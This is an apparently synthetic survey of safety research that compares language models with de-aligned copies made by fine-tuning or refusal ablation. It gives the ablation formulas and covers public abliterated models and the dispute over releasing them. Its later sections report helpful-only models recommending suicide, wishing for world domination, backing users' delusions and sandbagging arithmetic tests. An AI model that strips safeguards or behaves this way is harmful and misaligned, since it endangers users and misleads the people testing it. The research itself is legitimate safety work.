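# Red-teaming with de-aligned models: using uncensored variants to find what safety training covers

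## What a de-aligned model is and what comparing it with the original can show

A de-aligned model, popularly called "uncensored", is a language model whose safety training has been deliberately removed or weakened. Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Safety researchers test de-aligned models alongside the originals because a refusal shows little about what the model could otherwise have done.

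If a tester with permission to examine a program shows a model some of its code and asks how to find and fix the weakness, and the model replies that it cannot help, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or declines to use it. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, a University College London study of security tasks, add that an outside filter may have cut the answer short or the layout of the test question may have caused the failure. They ran three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 30 legitimate security tasks. The models refused 17% of the time and scored 0.46 on average, out of 1. Even if every refused task would have earned full marks, refusals could explain at most 0.17 of the missing 0.54. Most of the shortfall therefore had some other cause, which could not have been determined from the score alone.

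### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, and it picks up most of its knowledge this way. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Safety training overlaps with this stage. People rank candidate answers by how helpful and how harmless they are, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Chat models thus learn to obey and to refuse in the same rounds of tuning, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, so there is no separate safety module that a researcher could simply remove.

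Safety training usually does not delete what a model knows. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) gives the example of drug chemistry. A model that can explain how manufacturers make aspirin has much of the knowledge that is also relevant to illegal drugs, and removing that knowledge would damage the harmless answer. If safety training changes only the model's behaviour, a de-aligned version may reveal the knowledge that remains.

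*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) formally defines refusal as a function r(S, I, O), where S is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), I is the user's input and O is the model's output. The function equals 1 if the output shows that the model did not comply, and 0 otherwise. This definition does not depend on whether the request deserved a refusal, so a tester can count refusals without first deciding which were right. Real answers do not always fit these two values, and Isaac and Gervais distinguish outright refusals from hedged ones and partial compliance.

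The wording of a refusal may not show why the model refused. The guideline in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has people who label refusals ignore the phrase "As an AI" before judging the model's stated reason, because the phrase gives no reason. Without it, the refusal may contain only a statement that the model cannot fulfil the request. Internal activations, the numbers a model computes to produce each word, may be more informative. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals for safety diverge sharply in a model's final layers. That result comes from single questions under tightly controlled conditions and is not yet a tool for diagnosing an arbitrary refusal. A more direct method is to alter the model so that it stops refusing, then ask it the same question again.

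### Safeguards in the model and around it

Trained refusals are one safeguard among several. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds. The kinds differ in what happens to them when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter its parameters.

| Safeguard | How it works | With open weights |
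|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, or trains the model to lose the knowledge | Remains in the downloaded model, though further training can restore unlearned knowledge |
| Trained behaviour | Safety training makes the model refuse | Remains in the downloaded model, where a user can weaken it |
| Controls around the model | Filters check requests and answers; monitors watch for suspect behaviour | A user can run the model without them |
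| Access rules | The provider denies or withdraws service | Have no force once the weights are public |

Safety training changes which answers a model is likely to produce, whereas a filter can block an answer without changing the model's computation. De-alignment acts on the trained behaviour, so a de-aligned model's answer to a harmful request does not show that a hosted service built on the original would let the answer through. Safeguards around the model have also become more important. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

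Changes to the weights can threaten closed-weight models as well as open-weight ones, although Dombrowski and colleagues treat them as a threat to open-weight models alone. Users normally reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service. Bhardwaj and Poria weakened ChatGPT's refusals without holding its weights, by using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also counts leaked models among those at risk.

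### The matched pair and its three questions

The basic instrument of this research is the matched pair: an original model and its de-aligned version, which the tester runs on the same prompts, with the same settings and the same scoring. Bhardwaj and Poria write the history of such a pair as

M → M_s → M_u

where M is a helpful model before safety training, M_s the same model after it, and M_u the version after tampering. (Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations, as opposed to changing only its prompts.) The comparison is between M_s and M_u. Bhardwaj and Poria are explicit that M_u is not a recovered M, since safety training may have changed the model in ways that nobody can reverse. What they require of a good probe is invariance: it should break the refusals and leave the model's knowledge alone. On three general benchmarks their altered open models moved by about two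 points or less on average, which is reassuring but says nothing about changes those benchmarks do not measure.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to comply with all requests and used for internal evaluations. The model recommended suicide to users unprompted, probably as a side effect of that training. A tester would have been wrong to treat every difference between this model and the public GPT-4o as a capability that safety training had suppressed.

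The original and altered models need to be tested with identical settings because the system prompt alone can greatly change the results. Arditi and colleagues altered Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by removing its refusal direction, a direction in the internal activations whose removal reduces refusals. On 159 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time with Meta's default system prompt and 79.9% of the time without it. Anyone who tested the original with the system prompt and the altered version without it would attribute to the alteration an effect largely caused by the missing prompt.

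The most obvious use of a sound pair is to find out what the model can do when it does not refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to estimate the safety gap, which is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Compliance alone is a poor measure of this gap, because a model can refuse less without becoming much more capable. When Isaac and Gervais removed a single refusal direction from their Qwen models, the rate of unsafe answers to requests outside the permitted tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on legitimate security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Fine-tuning on security tasks raised the score to 0.87. Refusals could have hidden at most 0.17 of that 0.41 gain, so the fine-tuning must have taught the models something, even if only the expected form of an answer.

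Researchers also compare the two models to learn which behaviours the safety training produced. Bhardwaj and Poria put 101 questions to their models that invited political, racial, gender or religious bias. Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) gave 11 biased answers before fine-tuning on harmful answers and 75 after; ChatGPT gave 12 and then 57. They conclude that safety training had hidden biases already present in the models. The fine-tuning may instead have taught the models to answer badly in general, but the results for Vicuna, an open model trained by its makers to imitate ChatGPT's responses, count somewhat against this. One 7-billion-parameter version gave 72 biased answers before the same fine-tuning and 63 after, and Bhardwaj and Poria suggest that this model had no safety training against bias to remove. However, the count for an earlier Vicuna of the same size rose from 47 to 61. Together,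 the results are decent but not conclusive evidence that the fine-tuning uncovered existing biases rather than teaching new ones.

The last use is to measure how hard the behaviours are to remove. Bhardwaj and Poria call a safeguard shallow if it gives way easily, and deep if no systematic way around it is easy to find. By that standard ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 were shallow, because fine-tuning on 100 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.7% to 87.8%. A thousand examples worked better, but about two thousand brought no further gain, and Bhardwaj and Poria suspect that a run of that size changes the model more than it uncovers what was already there. This limits the whole approach, because a refusal that survives light tampering may be deep, or the method may have missed it. Heavier tampering can settle which is true, but it risks changing the model so much that the result no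 longer applies to the original.

### Why prompt testing gives a lower bound

Red-teaming is testing by attack, and most red-teaming of language models works through the input. The tester leaves the model unchanged and looks for a wording that obtains a forbidden answer, a prompt attack. Let h(x) be the harmfulness of a model's answer to input x, T the set of inputs that the tester tried, and X the set of all possible inputs. Then

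max h(x) over T ≤ max h(x) over X

and the two sides are equal only if T happens to include an input as bad as the worst one. Further prompts can raise the tester's estimate of the worst case and can never lower it. Exhausting X is hopeless. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe; with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the count is 10^100.

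A prompt test can miss much of the harmful output a model can produce. Bhardwaj and Poria report tests of ChatGPT on 200 harmful questions. It gave no harmful answers when asked plainly, but one published attack wording obtained them 0.5% of the time and another 72.8% of the time. A tester who knew only the weaker attack would have reported that the model was nearly perfect. An attack that works on one model can also fail on another. One wording succeeded on 74% of the questions with Anthropic's Claude 1.3 but only 0.6% with GPT-4. According to Bengio and colleagues, some recent models can also tell a test from real use, which is another reason to distrust a clean result.

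Che and colleagues compare tampering with a model to an overload test in engineering, where designers make buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. Tampering can reveal a model's behaviour without anyone having to find the right prompt, and in their experiments its success helped to predict the success of held-out prompt attacks. It does not give a mathematical upper bound on what prompts can elicit, because a clumsy alteration can uncover less than a clever prompt. A drastic alteration can also produce behaviour that no prompt would have drawn from the original model.

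Testers may also use an uncensored model to write prompt attacks against another system, since a safety-trained model may refuse. This is easy to confuse with comparing a de-aligned model with its original, but here the uncensored model is only a tool, and the results measure how well the other system resists those prompts. Isaac and Gervais distinguish prompt attacks, which change the context a model receives, from de-alignment, which changes the model or its internal computation.

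### History

The method took shape in 2023. According to Che and colleagues, Qi and colleagues showed that year that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could break the refusals of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken safety training. Bhardwaj and Poria turned this weakness into a deliberate test, which they called "parametric red-teaming" because it changes the model's parameters. Their fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers across six open models from 4.5% to 91.4%.

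In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that a model can be de-aligned without fine-tuning. In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they found a single refusal direction. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request for the health benefits of yoga. Removing this direction from a model's activations or weights is called refusal ablation, and hobbyists took it up under the name "abliteration".

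Paired evaluation became more systematic in 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues complained that developers of open-weight models typically tested only the safety-trained version before release. They published tools for testing a model before and after its safeguards are removed, with results for models of up to 405 billion parameters. Che and colleagues tested the same defended models against five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering. In 2026, Isaac and Gervais added controls, such as removing a random direction to see whether any disturbance of the model would reduce refusals. On the security tasks, this reduced refusals from 17% to 11%, exactly as much as removing the refusal direction did, so a fall in refusals proves little by itself. Their largest Qwen model had 3 billion parameters, and their full suite had only 60 prompts. Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are long superseded, so none of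 these percentages is a reliable estimate for the leading models of 2026.

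## Kinds of de-aligned model and how each is made

To get a matched pair, a researcher has to find or make a counterpart to the original model, and there are four options. The developer may have a helpful-only model. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the original on examples of compliance or ablate its refusal direction. The fourth option is the base model, which has only been pretrained. All four differ from the original in more than their refusals, which limits what each comparison can show.

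| Altered model | What changes | What stays | Who can get it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | The developer trains it to comply with every request | Knowledge and the ability to follow instructions | The developer, and outsiders whom the developer admits | Estimating what the model can do when it does not refuse |
| Fine-tuned variant | Further training pulls the weights towards a set of example answers | Most knowledge and skill, if the training is light | Anyone with open weights, and customers of some fine-tuning services | Measuring how much effort it takes to remove refusals |
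| Ablated model | One direction disappears from the activations or weights | Whatever does not depend on that direction | Anyone with open weights | Estimating capability, and finding behaviours that depend on the refusal direction |
| Base model | Instruction tuning and safety training are both absent | Knowledge from pretraining | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Checking whether a behaviour existed before the chat training |

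### Base models and helpful-only models

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) decide against using a base model in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, a study of how much usefulness models lose through safety training in different languages. A base model has not been trained to refuse, but it has not learned to follow instructions either, and it often fails to produce coherent dialogue. If it answers a question worse than the chat model does, the tester learns mainly that instruction tuning works.

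Base models do not always comply, either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse often and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. Safety training may therefore strengthen a tendency that began in pretraining. This gives base models a narrower use, which is to show that safety training is not the only source of a behaviour they already have.

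A helpful-only model avoids the problem of incoherent dialogue, and Yoon and colleagues call it the ideal stand-in in principle. But they note that developers keep these models to themselves, and that outsiders can't be sure one is entirely free of safety training, because developers usually build them as attack tools rather than experimental controls. Developers can make a helpful-only model in two ways. They can branch off before safety training and never teach the model to refuse, or they can take a finished chat model and train the refusals away. Only the first kind comes close to showing the model as it would have been without safety training. The second is a fine-tuned variant made by an insider, so readers of a developer's test results need to know which kind was used.

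### Fine-tuned variants and the Jinx models

Fine-tuning removes refusals by showing the model harmful requests together with answers that comply. In its ordinary form, the training adjusts the weights to reduce

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, yₜ is the word fragment at position t in the example answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that fragment. The sum runs over the whole answer. Nothing in it separates the willingness to answer from the content of the answer, so the same adjustment that makes compliance likelier also makes the examples' tone, length, layout, facts and mistakes likelier. If the examples contain good chemistry, the model may learn some chemistry from them, and a tester could then mistake the new knowledge for knowledge that refusals had hidden. If they are curt and careless, the altered model may do worse than the original for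 reasons unrelated to safety. A narrow set of bad examples can even cause emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour well outside the subject of the examples.

As a partial control, the researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the original model on harmless examples of the same length and style, then compare it with the copy trained on harmful ones. The subject matter cannot match completely, because harmful answers contain information that harmless ones leave out. Fine-tuning is also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models on public sites, cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology.

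*Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) is the best-documented attempt to give outsiders a helpful-only model. Zhao and Dong altered ten open-weight models from three families (DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss). They released the results because leading companies use helpful-only models internally to test their safety training, while academic researchers have nothing equivalent. They propose using Jinx as a reference and counting a model's safety training as failed if the model gives harmful answers resembling those of Jinx. They also suggest using it to write harmful examples for training filters, to give interpretability researchers a model without constraints, and to play an uncooperative agent in experiments with several models.

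Zhao and Dong define helpful-only models as models trained without safety constraints, but they made Jinx by removing the constraints from finished models. Jinx is therefore closer to a public variant than to a model that never had safety training. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 86% to zero for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 84% to zero for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model kept its score on a mathematics test (81.6% before, 81.3% after), while the smaller model's score fell from 75.0% to 63.3%. Zhao and Dong describe the loss of general ability across the series as minor. That description fits the larger model but understates the smaller model's loss, even allowing for a test of only 64 problems. A treatment that works well on one model can evidently damage a smaller model in the same series.

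### Refusal ablation step by step

Refusal ablation avoids example answers altogether. For each word fragment in a prompt, a model's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Arditi and colleagues averaged the vectors over harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused, and over harmless ones. Write the two averages as m₁ and m₂. The refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

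r = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖

Each layer gives a different candidate for r, as does each position at the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best removed refusals when they erased it and best produced refusals when they added it, while changing little else. They then erased r from every activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·r) r

The product h·r measures how far h points along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that refused prompts average (3, 4) and that ordinary prompts average (1, 4). The difference is (2, 0), so r = (1, 0). For a refused prompt with h = (3, 4), the product h·r is 3, and

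h′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

The second number is unchanged, but the first, the only one that differed between refused and ordinary prompts, is gone. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, and r usually has nonzero components in many of those positions, but the arithmetic is the same.

Erasing r in this way means intervening every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single change to the weights has the same effect. Each matrix W that writes into the activation vectors becomes

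W′ = W − r rᵀW

With r = (1, 0), the matrix r rᵀ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so W′ is W with its top row set to zero. When W would output (3, 4), W′ outputs (0, 4). The edit has to cover every matrix that writes into the vectors, or a later layer could put the direction back. The result is an ordinary model file that its maker can share and others can run without knowing the method. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

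The method does not make a model fully compliant. When Arditi and colleagues tested six ablated Llama 2 and Qwen models without a system prompt on a standard set of harmful requests, between 61% and 80% of each model's answers counted as successful attacks. The rest may include refusals as well as answers too poor to count.

Ablation may also work like some prompt attacks. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsensical string that made the model comply also suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length left it strong. If that holds widely, an ablated model is a reasonable stand-in for a model under a successful prompt attack. The evidence is preliminary because they tested only one string on one model.

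### Evidence for more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what their direction represents. It could be refusal or something that usually comes before refusal, such as harm or danger. Their method cannot easily separate these because it compares harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them. This targets refusal more directly, although the refused prompts will still tend to be the more harmful ones.

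Later research suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. When an attack suppressed refusal, a model could still represent the request as harmful internally. The same may be true of an ablated model, so its compliance is not evidence that it has lost the ability to recognise harm. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions, which they call concept cones, in which any direction can control refusal.

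Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treated the model as a person. The directions were related but distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. They report that erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

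They also erased each direction in turn and tested the models on a pool drawn from all the categories. Erasing the direction for core safety requests turned only 2% to 14% of the refusals into answers, depending on the model. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% into answers. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that erasing the safety direction removes most safety refusals, unless such refusals made up a small part of the pool. Still, the large gap between the two results suggests that the kinds of refusal share a component that a direction from any one category captures poorly.

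When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead of erasing them, all 11 pushed the models towards refusing everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. This partly supports the simpler account, because one direction can control refusal even if the model's own mechanism has many parts.

The prompts used to compute r matter a great deal when building a matched pair. A direction computed from safety refusals should leave the model able to say when a question lacks information. A direction computed from mixed kinds of refusal removes more refusals, but the altered model may then invent answers to requests it cannot fulfil, and a careless scorer could mistake those answers for capability that safety training had suppressed.

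### The case for ablation as the best stand-in

Yoon and colleagues needed a version of each model without safety training so that they could attribute any difference in usefulness to that training. They chose ablation, a fixed calculation that uses no training examples or gradient updates (the small corrections by which training changes weights). They argue that it therefore removes refusals and leaves knowledge and instruction-following intact. They ruled out base models and helpful-only models. They also rejected fine-tuning, which many hobbyists use after ablation to repair lost ability, because the new training examples would affect the comparison. Training two models from scratch, with and without safety data, would give a cleaner comparison, but it costs too much at full scale. Developers also do not publish their safety data, so outsiders could not be sure that the two training recipes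 differed only in that data.

The argument against fine-tuning is sound, but the lack of gradient updates is weaker support for the claim that nothing else changes. In the example with two numbers, ablation also moves the average ordinary prompt from (1, 4) to (0, 4), and it removes anything else the model had stored along r. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest ablated model in each of five families with its original. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 points in either direction, but all five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse, so the drop may not mean lost knowledge, but it does show that the edit affects more than outright refusals.

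Data also enter through the prompts that define r. Yoon and colleagues call the procedure data-free, but although it needs no example answers, it does need example requests, and the results of Joad and colleagues show how much the choice of requests can matter. The ablated models that Yoon and colleagues list are a third party's ready-made versions on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, so whether ablation is the only change to them depends on what the uploader did.

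Ablation can also leave some effects of safety training in place. Safety training may change how cautious an answer is, which facts it includes and what tone it takes, and removing a refusal direction does not necessarily undo those changes. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggested that, apart from refusal, their models behaved much as before. This suits a tester who wants to see hidden capability, but ablation is only a partial solution for someone who wants the model as it would have been without safety training.

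Before comparing languages, Yoon and colleagues checked whether ablation had harmed their stand-in model's performance on ordinary tasks more in some languages than in English. The average differences were 0.6 to 1.9 points. This supports their comparison between languages, because equal damage cancels out, but the damage could still distort a study of absolute capability.

In a better second check, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from its base. The versions differed only in one slice of the training data, which held safety examples for one and ordinary instructions for the other. A judge model then compared answers to harmless questions that looked sensitive. In English, the version without safety examples scored 57.9% against its partner, and an ablated 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 57.4% against its original. In Chinese, the two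 methods gave different results, at 41.5% and 55.6%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to heavier safety training in Chinese in the released model. They may be right, but ablation damage, the difference in size or the different training recipes could also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that ablation may affect other abilities and that full retraining would give a better-controlled comparison. Their argument supports ablation as the default for outsiders who want to estimate a model's capability without teaching it anything, but it does not establish that an ablated model is an unaligned one. Comparing a pair of models trained with and without safety examples gives stronger evidence that a behaviour comes from safety training, even if the models have to be small.

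### The public supply

Researchers often download an altered model from a public site instead of making one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face in 2025 by searching for words such as "uncensored". The search terms also included "roleplay", so the count probably covers some models that nobody de-aligned. Selected modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones. About a quarter of the requests to modified models still did not get a compliant answer, so an "uncensored" label is a poor guarantee of compliance.

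Ablation has since become the most common method. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counted over 6,000 ablated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Free software that automates the procedure has contributed much to this growth. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times investigation from the same month, describes how reporters used one such tool, Heretic, to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and downloads overstate the number of users because one person may download the same model repeatedly.

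Companies now also sell access to de-aligned models. In 2026 a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a service built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company edits the weights to remove refusals and claims that the model's reasoning and coding abilities carry over "unchanged". The TruthfulQA results are a reason to want evidence for that claim. The company also told Gizmodo that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A tester who uses only the service cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from the original training or from limits the company added, so a downloaded model is better for a matched pair.

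"Uncensored" can also describe a model edited with a different aim. Multiverse Computing (2026) removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics from GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, and sells the edited versions, which it says are as accurate as the originals. Someone who downloaded one to study refusals about weapons could find the original safety training largely in place.

### The dispute over release

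Supporters of release make different arguments. Zhao and Dong want outside researchers to have what company researchers have. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, Abliteration's co-founder wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers without a model refusing to help. Weidmann regards models as tools like search engines, and told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* quotes a researcher, Rambhatla, who defends open weights, which all of this depends on, as essential to research and accountability. She does so even though her team found that current defences against tampering are too weak to guarantee safety.

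Opponents object that people other than defenders can use the models. NPR cites a report by the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. SC Media reports that Abliteration has not yet introduced robust identity checks, which weakens the claim that its service is for defenders.

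The disagreement is largely about how much a ready-made model adds to what people could already do. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing their method made refusals only slightly easier to remove, because fine-tuning could already remove them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, draws a gloomier conclusion from a similar premise: refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model, so the developer's original release may be the irreversible step. On this view, the decision to publish the weights matters more than the altered copies. The article's pilot benchmark found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in ablated models.

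That reasoning works better for a published formula than for a finished model. Weidmann's figures come to roughly 3,700 downloads for each model made, which suggests that far more people use altered models than make them. A ready-made copy removes the remaining effort, which helps the least skilled people most. A researcher who can ablate a large model for a few dollars has little need for a public copy. The research case is stronger for a model like Jinx, because sharing it lets different laboratories test the same thing, but controlled access for researchers would also allow that.

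Zhao and Dong defend releasing Jinx by arguing that the open-weight models of 2025 were not capable enough to pose significant risks, and they call it a laboratory toy. They also say that nobody should make the models accessible to end users, which is hard to reconcile with putting them on Hugging Face. They plan to extend the series to more advanced models, and they would have to make the argument about capability again for each one.

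### What authors withhold

Zhao and Dong published their altered models but not their method, which they describe only as a relatively simple recipe. Withholding the method protects less than it might seem to, since anyone who wants a model that does not refuse can use theirs. It also greatly limits other researchers, who can repeat the tests on the same ten models but cannot apply the same treatment to another model or train a control copy on harmless examples. They also cannot find out whether the 8-billion-parameter model lost its skill at mathematics because of the removal itself or because of what the recipe taught it.

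Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, published their formulas and code. This allowed Joad and colleagues to recompute the direction for other kinds of refusal and show that the single-direction account was incomplete.

Harmful answers are easier to leave out. Both *Jinx* and the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues print only the opening lines of their examples, and a reader can follow the argument without the rest. But without full answers, nobody outside the team can check whether an answer that an automatic judge marked as harmful was accurate or could have helped someone do harm. A team can partly address this by letting a few vetted reviewers read a sample and publishing how often they agreed with the judge.

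## Checking that only the safety training has changed

A matched pair isolates the effect of safety training only if the two models are otherwise the same, and they usually aren't. Removing refusals can also make a model worse at arithmetic, more optimistic or more likely to agree with delusions. A faulty file or a crude scoring method can make two models that behave alike appear different. Testers can check for most of these errors, but no single check catches them all.

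### Side effects in helpful-only models

Even a developer's own helpful-only model, which should be the cleanest stand-in because the developer controls all of its training, can differ from the released model in more than its safety training. OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o by filtering safety-related requests and refusals out of its later training data, then rewarding it for answering every query, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a grading model marked 7% of its answers to a set of 44 test questions as misaligned. In about half of those answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. These subjects are close to the ones on which the model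 had learned to comply. A helpful-only model can also keep some refusals, as the helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did in some subject areas.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) looked for such problems in five models: Jinx 32B, which Zhao and Dong made from Qwen3-32B; helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; and an ablated Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters.

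Jinx, the modified Sonnet 4 and the ablated Qwen all showed some emergent misalignment, Jinx by far the most. When asked eight open-ended questions, Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions, wished for world domination and sometimes invented system instructions to ignore human laws. The modified Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and in most of them it wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. It was also more willing than the original to express unorthodox political views.

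The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did too. A tester who assumed that the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 never refuses would mistake some of its refusals for a lack of ability. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret when a user questioned them about a harmful answer, and called the answer inappropriate. Khursheed and colleagues infer that these models had not learned helpful-only behaviour very deeply. A single-question test can therefore give different results from a longer conversation.

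Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and the ablated Qwen all supported users' delusions. Training a model not to refuse may have taught it not to contradict people either. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. Testers can therefore check a model by instructing it to refuse harmful requests. A model that had lost only its safety training should still follow that instruction, so one that cannot has lost more than its default refusals.

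Political questions show that counting refusals can be misleading. Alibaba's Qwen models are trained not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In a reply beneath the published post, one of the researchers gave results for such questions with the models' reasoning switched on. The original Qwen3.5 refused or followed the party's line 93.5% of the time. It followed the line in 72.5% of its answers, so the other 21% were refusals. The ablated version never refused, but pro-government answers replaced the refusals, and it followed the party's line 96.5% of the time. Jinx did better, but it still followed the line in half of its answers and refused in another 5%. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 refused or followed the line 6.7% of the time.

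### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most awkward side effect for anyone measuring capability. Khursheed and colleagues repeated a 2024 test in which a model does simple arithmetic after reading that a high score will interfere with a goal in its system prompt. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their originals, or less often.

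Part of the gap between the two versions of Opus may come from the ordinary model recognising the test, however. In its written reasoning, ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the scenario as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The ordinary model might sandbag more in a scenario that it found convincing. The gap also appeared only when the system prompt set a goal, so it need not affect a capability test that sets none. But the finding means that a low score from a helpful-only model is not automatically an upper limit on the original's ability. Testers can check for sandbagging by running the same harmless tasks with and without a stated reason to fail.

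### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers have not published how they made most of these models, so tests on the finished models cannot show what caused the side effects. Khursheed and colleagues therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They first trained on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training went on.

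The control copies were trained on the same amount of harmless data instead of the examples of harmful compliance. They seldom complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so the examples of harmful compliance, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused the faults in the other copies. The control covered only the training on examples, so it does not show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

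The style of the examples may matter as much as their subject. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues kept the harmful prompts fixed and took the compliant answers from three different models. The amount of misalignment varied with the model that wrote the answers, although the researchers describe these runs as cursory. A reader who had spent a week on similar experiments commented that plainly written answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. The comment is unpublished, but it is a further reason to match the style of the harmless control set to the harmful set.

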